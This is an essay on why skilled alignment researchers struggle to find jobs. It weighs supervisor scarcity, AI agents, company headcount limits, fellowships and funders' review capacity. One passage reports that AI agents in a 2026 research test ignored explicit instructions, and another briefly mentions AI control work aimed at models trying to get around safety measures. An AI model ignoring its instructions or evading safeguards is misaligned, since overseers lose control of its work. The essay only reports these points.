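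Brooks called the rule an "outrageous oversimplification", and it was about projects that are already late. Alignment research rarely has a delivery date. But someone who expects dangerous AI systems within two years is in a similar position, because a newcomer who needs a year of training has only a year left to make up for the time spent training them. Teams can also reduce the amount of communication they need by dividing the work. If a team of twenty splits into four groups of five, with one lead in each group talking to the other leads, 46 pairs of people need to communicate instead of 190. This makes the larger team workable, but it requires four leads, so the shortage of supervisors still limits growth.

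Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than most, made a more pessimistic argument in 2023. Soares wrote that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In Soares's view, people with the vision to open a promising direction nearly always open a new one instead of speeding up somebody else's. Good support might make such a person about twice as fast, but adding a second such person would not have that effect.

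If Soares is right, neither the best original thinkers nor the team would gain much from their joining someone else's team. This is a reason for them to work alone, but it differs from the overflow argument because it would apply even if every team had unfilled positions.

Employers' preferences suggest that Soares's claim does not hold for much current safety work. According to MATS, technical employers strongly preferred "Iterators", researchers who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, which would make little sense if adding researchers did not help. Soares was sceptical that such incremental work would change much, so the disagreement is partly about which research matters. The difficulty of stacking is a reason for the rare person with a new agenda to work independently, but a much weaker one for an engineer who wants to continue a project that a mentor suggested.

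### Large organisations and small ones

If the number of supervisors limits hiring, large organisations should be able to hire more people than small ones, because they have more supervisors. Gibrat's law, the usual starting assumption in economics, holds that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. At 10% growth a year, an organisation of 200 people adds 20 and an organisation of ten adds one.

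When Hobbhahn argued for founding more safety organisations, one reader objected that most people capable of founding an organisation could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn replied that existing organisations were hiring so slowly that a person could build a team faster by starting a new one, and that someone with a different research agenda might have no place in an existing organisation. The reader knew of no evidence that small companies usually add more people than large ones, and asked why AI safety should be an exception. Another reader had also favoured expanding existing organisations, but changed position after talking to people at several of them. Larger organisations had turned out to be harder to manage and slower to change direction, and a mistake by one team could damage the reputation of the others.

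The critic is probably right about totals, but whether a lead should join an existing organisation or found a new one depends on how many places the lead would create at each. If a lead could supervise four juniors at either, the existing organisation is better because it already has an accountant, a lawyer and someone to run recruitment. The new organisation is better if the existing one would not let the lead hire anyone, for example because of a limit on headcount.

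Large companies can also move existing staff into safety work, whereas a nonprofit with ten staff has nobody to transfer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the working time the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from existing researchers who moved from other work, but OpenAI did not say how much came from each. Researchers who move within the company already know its systems and people, which is the kind of experience that Penrose thought a firm could not hire. MATS likewise found that AI companies mostly use their own engineers for jobs putting safety methods into their products. A company can therefore expand its safety work considerably while hiring few people from outside, which does not help rejected applicants.

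### Learning to supervise

Supervising can also be learned, and some of it does not require an outstanding researcher. 80,000 Hours argues that people with experience as project managers, people managers or executive coaches can make excellent research managers, as long as they have some familiarity with AI safety research. If a lead has twenty hours a week for supervision and each junior needs five, the lead can take four juniors. If a research manager takes over two of each junior's five hours, for planning, progress checks and conflicts with colleagues, the lead can take six. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that one good head of operations might similarly allow an organisation to hire several more researchers.

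Organisations have found these people hard to recruit. According to 80,000 Hours, one reason is that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves instead of managing other people's. Higher pay or status could change that preference, and so ease part of the shortage, within a year or two. The rest will take longer, because supervisors also need research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising directions and priorities without constant guidance. MATS found that this was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. A former project manager can make sure that the engineer has a plan and keeps to it, but may not think to ask whether the test questions were also in the training data.

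### Whether AI agents relieve supervisors or add to their work

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could loosen the limit by helping juniors with questions they would otherwise take to a senior colleague. Agents could also tighten it, because they need supervision themselves and can do some of the work that teams used to give to juniors.

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 mostly described the second effect. They found that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed and corrected the AI's bad designs, while juniors often accepted its work and built tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement who could direct AI systems. MATS called this the "automation paradox"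 because automation seemed to raise the standard for newcomers instead of lowering it.

Agents have become much more capable since then. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. An ordinary researcher there now often directs as many agents as a lead in the model has juniors.

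Some of this does save senior people's time. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), described teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them. If each junior brings a lead five hours of questions a week and agents answer one hour's worth, a lead with twenty hours a week can take five juniors instead of four.

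But the agents also take up people's time. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. This is the same kind of checking that the lead did for the engineer, so checking agents' work leaves less time for checking juniors' work.

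Researchers seem to value the agents highly in that competition. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and three months is too short to capture the main long-term benefit of juniors, which is that some later become leads. In the model, if teams replaced half their juniors with agents, leaving two juniors per lead, the growth in leads would fall from 10% a year to 2.5%, though the teams might produce more research in the meantime.

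That loss would matter less if agents could soon do the lead's job as well. The evidence is mixed. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the key ideas in their part of the work on its latest models, iXBT reports, although the AI helped carry them out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test from August 2026 in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them based on poor data, and they ignored explicit instructions. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging.

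Agents' judgement is improving, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment that compared its AI, Claude, with human researchers in choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. One OpenAI researcher said they were still better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but were not at all sure this would last.

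For now, AI agents make scarce supervision a bigger obstacle for newcomers, even where they speed up the research. They reduce the need for people who can only carry out someone else's plan, and they give senior researchers another use for their time. If agents learn to choose research directions and catch subtle errors reliably, they could give junior researchers much of the help a lead provides, and scarce supervision would quickly become less of an obstacle.

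Independent researchers can use agents too, and may benefit more from their answers because they have no colleagues to ask. But they can't easily match what companies spend. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. Over a working year, that would be more than half a million dollars, about six times what Wentworth was living on as an independent researcher. A cheaper set of agents could still run the engineer's experiments at home, but the engineer would have to notice without a lead's help that a third of the test questions were in the training data.

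## Limits on hiring that employers and funders choose

Some teams turn away applicants they could supervise, as MATS found at larger organisations with internal limits on headcount. Applicants can't tell this apart from a shortage of supervisors, because the rejection letter is the same. The difference matters for the overflow argument because a company can approve more posts in its next budget, while developing more research leads takes a field years.

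### How companies divide up their posts

In a large company, a team usually needs an approved post before it can hire, even if it has found a good candidate. Senior management decides how many people the company will employ and divides the new posts among departments, which divide them among teams. Suppose a safety team has eight juniors and three research leads who can each supervise four. It could take on four more juniors, but if management approves only one post, it can hire only one, however many excellent people apply. The head of the team can ask for more posts, but has to compete with departments such as sales, which can cite the revenue they bring in.

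MATS did not name the organisations with this problem or say how many there were. Many of the people it interviewed were team leads and hiring managers, who often want bigger teams than their superiors will pay for. The superiors might have disagreed that there was room for more staff.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of which roles AI companies choose to fill. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The analysis does not count safety roles separately, and a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

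A group's share of a company's staff can also fall while the group grows quickly. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises an Anthropic report on its own workforce, in which technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees over a year. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says the company tripled in size in a year. If both changes cover the same year, then for every 100 employees at the start, 61 of them technical, there were 300 at the end, 168 of them technical, so the technical staff almost tripled too. A safety team could likewise double in size while its share of the company shrank.

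Companies also change how much safety work they want. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team, and within a year it had dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) describes a year in which OpenAI posted fewer safety-relevant jobs and Google DeepMind posted more. By July 2026 OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The time its researchers spent on safety also grew during the year. The number of people able to supervise alignment research surely changed much less over those years than OpenAI's plans did.

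### Counting safety staff

AI companies do not publish how many of their employees work on safety. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked for the numbers in early 2026, and when the companies declined, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column, reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

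Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. This method misses people who do safety work but don't mention it online. It can also overcount, because the firm included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The firm's definition of safety covered alignment, security and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health.

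OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so the estimate of 119 safety staff there left out many people whose job is to reduce risks. This is plausible, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to an ordinary training team. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim without the company's figures.

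The number of safety staff depends heavily on the definition. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which includes only technical safety researchers, counts 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Glass.ai's total, which also includes xAI, is more than four times as large, and the six months between the two counts can't explain most of the difference. The narrower count is closer to the jobs that rejected alignment researchers want, though the broader one better measures how the companies divide their staff. Even if Glass.ai missed half the safety staff, safety staff would make up less than 7% of employees.

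A company may have a small share of safety researchers because it looked for more and failed to find them, not because it chose to hire few. When Google DeepMind's safety team advertised for staff in early 2025, Rohin Shah, one of its leaders, wrote that people were by far its biggest bottleneck. Shah estimated that, for increases of up to 25%, adding a given percentage of staff would have about ten times the impact of adding the same percentage of computing power.

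Yet according to Google DeepMind, about ten members of the team had over the previous year supervised around 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. If the 2025 field count's figure of 30 staff is roughly right, the team supervised more external researchers than it employed people.

Google DeepMind could not have hired all fifty. Guiding a short outside project takes much less time than managing an employee for years, and Shah tended to recommend outside projects for topics where the company had no special advantage. But if five such projects take as much of a mentor's time as one employee, the ten mentors could instead have managed ten more employees, equal to a third of the team. Shah might have considered even that too many at once, since according to the same post, when a team grows by more than 25% in a short time, the last person hired can do more harm than good.

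### Posts that companies fill from inside

Even when a company approves new safety posts, outsiders may have little chance of getting them. MATS distinguishes research jobs, where people develop and test new safety methods, from implementation jobs, where they put those methods into products.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model less likely to help someone build a biological weapon. The engineer who adds this to the product has to make sure the model still answers a nursing student's question about toxins and hasn't become worse at coding or following instructions. This work requires years of software experience and familiarity with the company's systems, which people outside the company can't study, so companies tend to give these jobs to engineers they already employ.

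This is a sensible way to fill a post quickly, but the company could also pay to train newcomers. Some of the people MATS interviewed suggested that fellowships should let participants practise on large shared codebases, which would reduce that cost. For now, fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have a speciality such as testing language models. An engineer who wants implementation work may do better to take an ordinary job at the company and transfer later, although that could mean spending a few years making AI systems more powerful.

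Companies have also decided to hire fewer junior staff. NDTV reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. By April 2026 the company's engineering and research teams were giving junior posts less priority, and about a third of managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI. These figures cover all technical departments, so safety teams may differ.

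The number of juniors hired may have fallen much less than their share of hires. If technical hiring tripled, a drop from 27% to 9% would leave the number of juniors hired unchanged. But more people are now looking for junior posts, and a company that triples in size without hiring more beginners than before does not reduce the surplus of applicants.

### Fellowships as a middle position

Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships, which give people a mentor and an income without a permanent job. The details below come from the companies' own pages.

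| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, sometimes longer | Just under five months |
| Pay | $3,850 a week in the US | A monthly stipend; the announcement gives no amount |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support |
| Access | Mostly open models and public services | No access to internal systems |
| Hired afterwards | Over 35% | No figures; the first group finishes in February 2027 |

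Anthropic's stipend for fellows works out to about $200,000 a year, roughly half the salary it advertises for alignment researchers. Anthropic tells applicants that it does not guarantee a job. Fellows work mainly with tools that an independent researcher could also use, but they get regular advice from someone at the company and far more money for computing. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose among them.

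The hiring figures differ between pages, partly because they measure different things. The earlier figures, over 40% and 25 to 50%, were for job offers. The newest figure, from Anthropic's call for its January 2027 cohort, is for past fellows who joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, and it is over 35%. Some people decline offers, so the newest figure doesn't necessarily mean the company has become less willing to hire fellows.

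More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. If the 35% applies to all of them, Anthropic has hired about 70, which is a lot of people for AI safety. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Former fellows would still account for less than 2% of that growth.

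Some of the other fellows may have been good enough to hire but had no approved position to fill. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many fellows their mentors recommended for hiring and how many of those received offers. If mentors recommended 120 out of 200 and the company made offers to 80 of them, the other 40 would be the people the overflow argument is about.

OpenAI's fellowship is too new for such figures. OpenAI (2026) says the program is meant to support independent safety research and develop talent, and fellows must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. OpenAI's own safety work increased during 2026, which is evidence against reading the timing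 as a sign that temporary outsiders were replacing permanent staff. Fellows without access to internal systems also could not replace a team that tests unreleased models.

### Nonprofits and the fear of growing too fast

A nonprofit's funder may limit hiring, for example by paying for five new posts when the director asked for fifteen. Kidd argued in November 2025 that AI safety grantmakers had held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately, because they thought rapid growth was risky. Kidd traced part of this caution to an influential 2022 memo, which warned that building a mass movement would dilute the field's quality.

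Kidd accepted that holding an organisation back can be right in a particular case, and described the post as mostly opinion, with less evidence than Kidd would have liked. The post does not name an organisation that a funder held back. A grantmaker who gave less than an organisation asked for may have doubted its research, or may have been short of money, a common problem in 2023.

Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit founded in 2021, shows why a funder might be cautious. It grew quickly at first and then shrank. It also changed direction and became best known for its work on AI control, which develops safety measures designed to work even if a model is trying to get around them.

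Redwood may have contracted because it hired more people than it could use well. Alternatively, its early research directions may have turned out less promising than it had hoped, so it no longer needed the people it had hired for them. In that case, slower hiring would have made the change less painful, but Redwood would still have had to change course. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A nonprofit that never has to shrink may also be growing too cautiously.

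Part of the worry about dilution is that the average researcher would produce less. Suppose ten researchers each produce 10 units of useful work a year, and ten weaker ones join who each produce 4. The average falls from 10 to 7, but the total rises from 100 to 140. Kidd argued along these lines that a larger field would achieve more even if the average researcher were weaker, and thought that funders and selective programmes could keep their standards high while more people entered the field.

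This works only if the newcomers don't slow everyone else down. If the original ten spend so much time training, checking and coordinating that each person's output falls from 10 to 5, the total is 90, less than before anyone joined, even though the newcomers' own output hasn't changed. The dispute is therefore largely about how much newcomers reduce their colleagues' output, which nobody in this debate has measured. Shah's warning about growing by more than 25% implies that the reduction can be large when many people arrive at once. The same ten newcomers might be well worth hiring if their arrivals were spread over three years.

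Harder coordination and shared reputation are weaker reasons to limit the field. A team of fifty may need several meetings for a decision that a team of five could make in one, and a careless paper from one group can embarrass every other group in the organisation. Having more organisations instead of larger ones can reduce both problems. A funder who worries about them should be more willing to support a new group than to pay for an existing one to double in size.

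Part of the reputational risk remains, however, because outsiders often judge the AI safety field as a whole. If a new group publishes an alarming result that turns out to come from a coding error, policymakers may take the next result less seriously, even if it comes from a different group.

### Whether AI companies are a fair comparison

Kidd contrasted the caution in AI safety with the approach of the leading AI companies, which had grown two- to threefold a year without seeming to worry about dilution. Anthropic grew at this rate, going from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. It kept releasing some of the world's most capable models during that time, which is good evidence that an organisation doing difficult technical work can grow this fast and remain effective.

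Some features of that growth are difficult for a nonprofit to copy. Anthropic could attract experienced people with shares, and its outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper at the end of June 2026. It also came to rely less on beginners, who need the most supervision. Much of the growth was in sales, finance and recruitment, although the technical departments grew almost as fast.

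A bigger difference is that safety teams get slower feedback on their hiring. If a company hires poor salespeople, revenue suffers within months, and if its engineers make a model worse, tests and customers soon reveal it. A safety team that hires people with poor judgement may publish as many papers as before, and it could take years to discover that the papers studied the wrong problem, or that a method which worked in experiments fails on a more capable model. A safety organisation could therefore keep growing long after its research began to deteriorate.

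Safety teams that have grown quickly would be a closer comparison. The growth that Kidd reported at Anthropic's alignment science team and FAR.AI shows that safety research groups can double or triple in a year. Independent reviewers could check whether quality suffered by comparing research from before and after the expansion without knowing when each paper was written. Until someone does this, the companies' growth is a good reason to doubt that 25% a year is a natural limit, but it is weak evidence that a safety team could triple every year without its research getting worse.

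### Changing the employer's decision

When an employer chooses its own hiring limit, the number of qualified people who go unhired depends partly on that choice. If the four companies in Glass.ai's estimate had raised the share of safety staff from 3.4% to 5%, they would have needed about 180 more people. The whole field seems to add roughly 275 posts a year. Some of the 180 would have come from other departments, and the companies might not have had enough supervisors for the rest. Still, even this modest change could noticeably reduce the number of qualified people who go unhired.

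People who want more alignment research could therefore put pressure on employers instead of paying for people to work alone. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that criticism from staff, journalists and advocates has achieved a lot for little effort. Many employees want their company to behave well, and companies fear they will struggle to hire and keep the people they need if staff come to see them as the villains. Wiblin is writing about companies' general conduct, such as lobbying, and gives no example of pressure that created safety posts. But the same fear could plausibly influence how many safety posts a company approves.

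A company asked to hire more safety staff could give engineers new titles, or count everyone who fixes security flaws, and report a doubled safety workforce without doing any additional alignment research. Critics would do better to ask for staff numbers by type of work, with permanent staff and fellows counted separately, and for the number of posts that went to outsiders. They have reason to ask every year, because companies can abandon safety teams, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

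People whom the companies want to hire or keep have the most influence over these decisions. A senior researcher with offers from two companies can ask each how many people its safety team will be allowed to recruit, and turn down the one with the worse answer. An engineer whom every team has rejected has no such leverage, and even a successful campaign for more posts may not create any until the next budget. If the companies approve more posts, a grant that supports the engineer until those posts open may be enough.

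## Money and the people who give it out

A team can have permission to hire and a research lead with time to spare, but still reject an engineer because it cannot pay another salary. This looks like any other rejection to the engineer, but a donor could end the shortage within weeks. The engineer would then have a manager and colleagues instead of a personal grant.

### Would a grant fill a post tomorrow?

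Suppose a donor gives $250,000 to each of two nonprofits that rejected the engineer. The first was funding-constrained. A research lead had already chosen a project and only the salary was missing, so the director calls the engineer that afternoon. The second nonprofit leaves the money in the bank because both of its research leads already supervise as many people as they can.

A donor can check whether more money would help a team hire by asking whom it would hire, who would supervise that person and when they could start. Directors want the donation and may be too hopeful, so the results of earlier grants are better evidence. If a team's budget doubled last year and it still has the same number of researchers, something other than money was probably limiting its hiring. The length of the grant also matters, because a careful director may refuse to create a permanent job with one year of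 funding, even with a supervisor and a good candidate waiting.

It is less clear whether money is the constraint when a funder has enough but nobody has had time to judge the team's proposal. The team can truthfully say that it cannot afford to hire while the funder truthfully says that it has plenty to give. A larger endowment would not help, but another person to read proposals might let the team fill the post. This grant-review constraint probably explains much of the disagreement about whether AI safety has enough money.

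### Idle money, and then FTX

Several posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum between 2019 and 2021 described a field with money to spare and too few people able to judge proposals. Their reasoning was that a funder who gives money to anyone who asks will pay for a lot of pointless work, so it checks applicants' credentials, reads their earlier research and asks experts about them. These checks take time and favour people who already have a reputation. The funder can't easily tell a newcomer's excellent plan from a hopeless one, so it rejects both and keeps the money.

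Funders trusted founders who had built a reputation at an existing organisation, so new organisations could form only as fast as existing ones trained people who then left. One suggested remedy was to vet applicants much more thoroughly, such as by talking to them every day for a week instead of for an hour. A funder who did that could back unknown people but would need many more reviewers.

Money then became even easier to get when the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave large sums to AI safety with a low bar for applicants. FTX collapsed in 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some nonprofits never got grants they had counted on, and that others faced demands to return money they had already received.

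FTX's collapse could leave the field worse off than if FTX had never given anything. Suppose there is money for 100 researchers and 100 good people want the work. A new funder doubles the money, and another 100 people leave their jobs to join. When the funder disappears, there is again money for 100, but now 200 people need it, even though the number of supervisors has not changed.

### The tight year of 2023

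By July 2023, grantmakers were telling John Wentworth that they were short of money. Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that for several years they had funded everything they found promising and had money left over, but that this had changed in the previous month or two. A recent grant round called Lightspeed had reportedly received far more promising applications than it could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying for Wentworth's own research, was also short of money.

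Wentworth thought that grants for retraining, junior researchers and recruitment now made much less sense. Paying to train people is worthwhile when good researchers are scarce, but if a funder already has more good proposals than money, training more researchers only adds applicants it can't fund. Engineers who want a year's salary to learn on the job would therefore be among the first to lose out when money is short.

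Wentworth was not a grantmaker and said the evidence was mostly word of mouth, but people with direct knowledge confirmed parts of it. Someone from the Long-Term Future Fund agreed in the discussion that the fund could use more money. Someone from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, said the center was funding-constrained. A commenter from FAR.AI said the organization could "definitely use more funding", though it would still rather hire a strong candidate than have them earn money elsewhere and donate it.

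Two months later, a reader of Hobbhahn's post on founding organisations reported that the Center for AI Safety was not hiring because it lacked money, and that FAR.AI would hire only one research engineer in the next few months. If the reports were right, both could have hired more people with a grant. Another reader objected that an organisation's failure to raise money does not prove that the field is short of it, because the organisation's work may not be worth funding. The first reader partly conceded the point. The objection matters to a donor choosing between organisations, but either way the applicants lost their chance of a job because of money.

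Others thought the field was short of grantmakers. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post had asked staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) about this at a conference, and they said they had too few qualified people to give the money out fast enough. Another person replied that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its standards after FTX collapsed because there was less money overall, which suggests that money was the limit.

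Both accounts could be true because the money and the reviewers were in different places. The same discussion includes figures for AI safety grants in 2022:

| | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $70 million | About $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | About $1.3 million | About $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than twice as many grants as Open Philanthropy with a fourteenth of the money. It was better placed to consider small applications, but Open Philanthropy had more money to fund them. Open Philanthropy already provided a large part of the fund's income, and one commenter suggested that the fund ask it for more.

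Spending a fixed amount of time reviewing each application also favours large grants. If every application took twenty hours to review, an Open Philanthropy reviewer would have given out about $65,000 per hour of work, and a reviewer at the smaller fund about $1,900. A funder with money and few reviewers will therefore give away more by supporting organisations it already knows. The commenter who compiled the figures thought a well-known organisation might find it easier to get $1 million than an individual would to get $10,000.

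### Ajeya Cotra's account

The best evidence on Open Philanthropy in 2023 is a reply to Hobbhahn's post that September by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior program officer there. Cotra had heard many people say that money was very tight. She answered that AI safety was a top priority for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to spend more, and that there were many projects it would be excited to fund, including some new organisations. But someone who read Hobbhahn's post and tried to found an organisation would not necessarily find it easy to get funding from Open Philanthropy.

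One reason was a shortage of staff. Three teams dealt with AI, and none could evaluate all the plausible proposals. The shortage was worst in technical safety, where Cotra, the only person focused mainly on funding technical research, had no team. One person was due to join in October, and Cotra expected that building much more capacity would take several months after that.

Cotra started making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and spent the first few months working full-time on applicants who had lost FTX money, mostly academics. After that, she spent much of her time on existing grants, renewals and proposals that advisers had referred to her. She wanted to keep the rest for hiring and for working out which research mattered most. She chose not to invite open applications because she could not have kept up with them, so she might never have read a proposal from a good team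 that nobody had referred to her.

The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had "a different and higher bar" for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain or do a doctorate. Cotra explained that funding a new organisation, especially one with young and inexperienced founders, often led to complications that did not arise with academic research or grants for changing careers.

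The staff shortage made this rule harder to apply. Senior staff had not had time to work out a policy on new organisations, so they had to think through each proposal from scratch, which took even more time. Cotra was very uncertain about the whole question and could imagine changing her mind.

### How a sensible rule can push people to work alone

Suppose a researcher with some management experience wants to start a group and employ the engineer and three others. The five of them need $150,000 each for a year, or $750,000 in total. The funder has a high bar for new organisations and turns the proposal down. All five then apply separately for grants to develop their own research, and the funder approves them. It still spends $750,000, but the five now work alone, although one of them would have supervised the other four.

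Each decision may be reasonable. If a personal grant fails, it ends after a year and one person looks for another job. A failed organisation may leave behind a lease, a dispute between its founders and several people out of work. But if the funder judges each application separately, it may not notice that its rules are producing independent researchers faster than positions where they could have had a manager.

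Open Philanthropy's rule did not push everyone into independent research, since Cotra's examples of the easier grants included doctorates and postdoctoral posts, which normally come with a supervisor. The Long-Term Future Fund favoured independent researchers more directly. One of its managers, replying in a personal capacity to the same post, guessed that even if donations doubled, the fund would probably support more independent researchers and its existing grantees before most new organisations.

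Some independent researchers in 2023 may have been working alone because funders found them easier to support that way. This fits the overflow argument's claim that established teams had no room, but it undermines the idea that nobody could have created more room.

Hobbhahn had proposed a compromise in the post that Cotra was answering. A funder would offer groups of up to five a standard "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, enough for about a year. The members could replicate or extend other people's research while they learned to work together, and could disband without much loss if the collaboration went badly. Using the same terms for every group would reduce the case-by-case thinking that Cotra had no time for.

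### More reviewers, more grants

Coefficient Giving's growth in 2025 suggests that reviewers had been scarce. Its technical safety team roughly tripled its staff that year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million. The team judged that the grants achieved about as much per dollar as before. New staff could not have given out so much more if the team had been short of money, and the extra grants should have been worse if it had been short of good proposals. However, the team was assessing its own grants, and the field also produced more projects worth funding that year.

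Even then, the team had only three people investigating grants in late 2025, or about $47 million in grants per person. When Coefficient Giving advertised for more AI grantmakers in spring 2026, it expected each new hire to give out over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant the money sat in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

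One commenter doubted that giving money away is so difficult, and named five well-known organisations, including Apollo Research and MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, brings in temporary staff who direct millions of dollars to groups like these within a month or two. The commenter argued that if this works, grantmaking can't be that hard, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

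A Coefficient Giving team lead replied that a good organisation could still be short of money for several reasons. It might want other donors to avoid depending on one, or the next things it would spend money on might be useful but not useful enough to fund. It might have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, when nobody had time to reassess it, or it might be waiting for its grant to be renewed. The last two are failures of review, and such an organisation could have rejected an applicant in 2026 because it couldn't pay another salary, even though Coefficient Giving had the money.

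The team lead also explained that the new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. In less than three years, Coefficient Giving had gone from hesitant about new organisations to actively trying to create them. It closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this, so founders it does not already know may have found it harder to have their proposals considered.

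Some groups are also short of money because of what they work on. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including organisations associated with the community around LessWrong. A group excluded by that decision could be unable to pay its staff even when the field as a whole had more money than it could spend.

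### Anthropic's stock market listing

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and the money its founders and staff have promised to charity could far exceed everything the field has received so far. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The potential donations come from three sources. The amounts below use the $83 price, and the estimate for employees uses TechCrunch's calculation of their pledges.

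| Source | Approximate value | When large amounts can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

These values change with the share price. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 on its third. In March, when Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion, Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, a third of their value at the listing.

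The founders' pledges are not binding. Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will get the money or when. They also have to wait longest to sell. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, most of their shares stay locked until the company publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027 or until a year after the listing, whichever comes sooner. They can transfer up to 29% of their shares after about six months, which would be worth about $41 billion if the 80% they pledged is worth $112 billion.

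Employees can act sooner. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. Many employees also put donations into donor-advised funds, which give them the tax benefit immediately and let them choose the charities later. These funds don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year, so money can stay in them for years.

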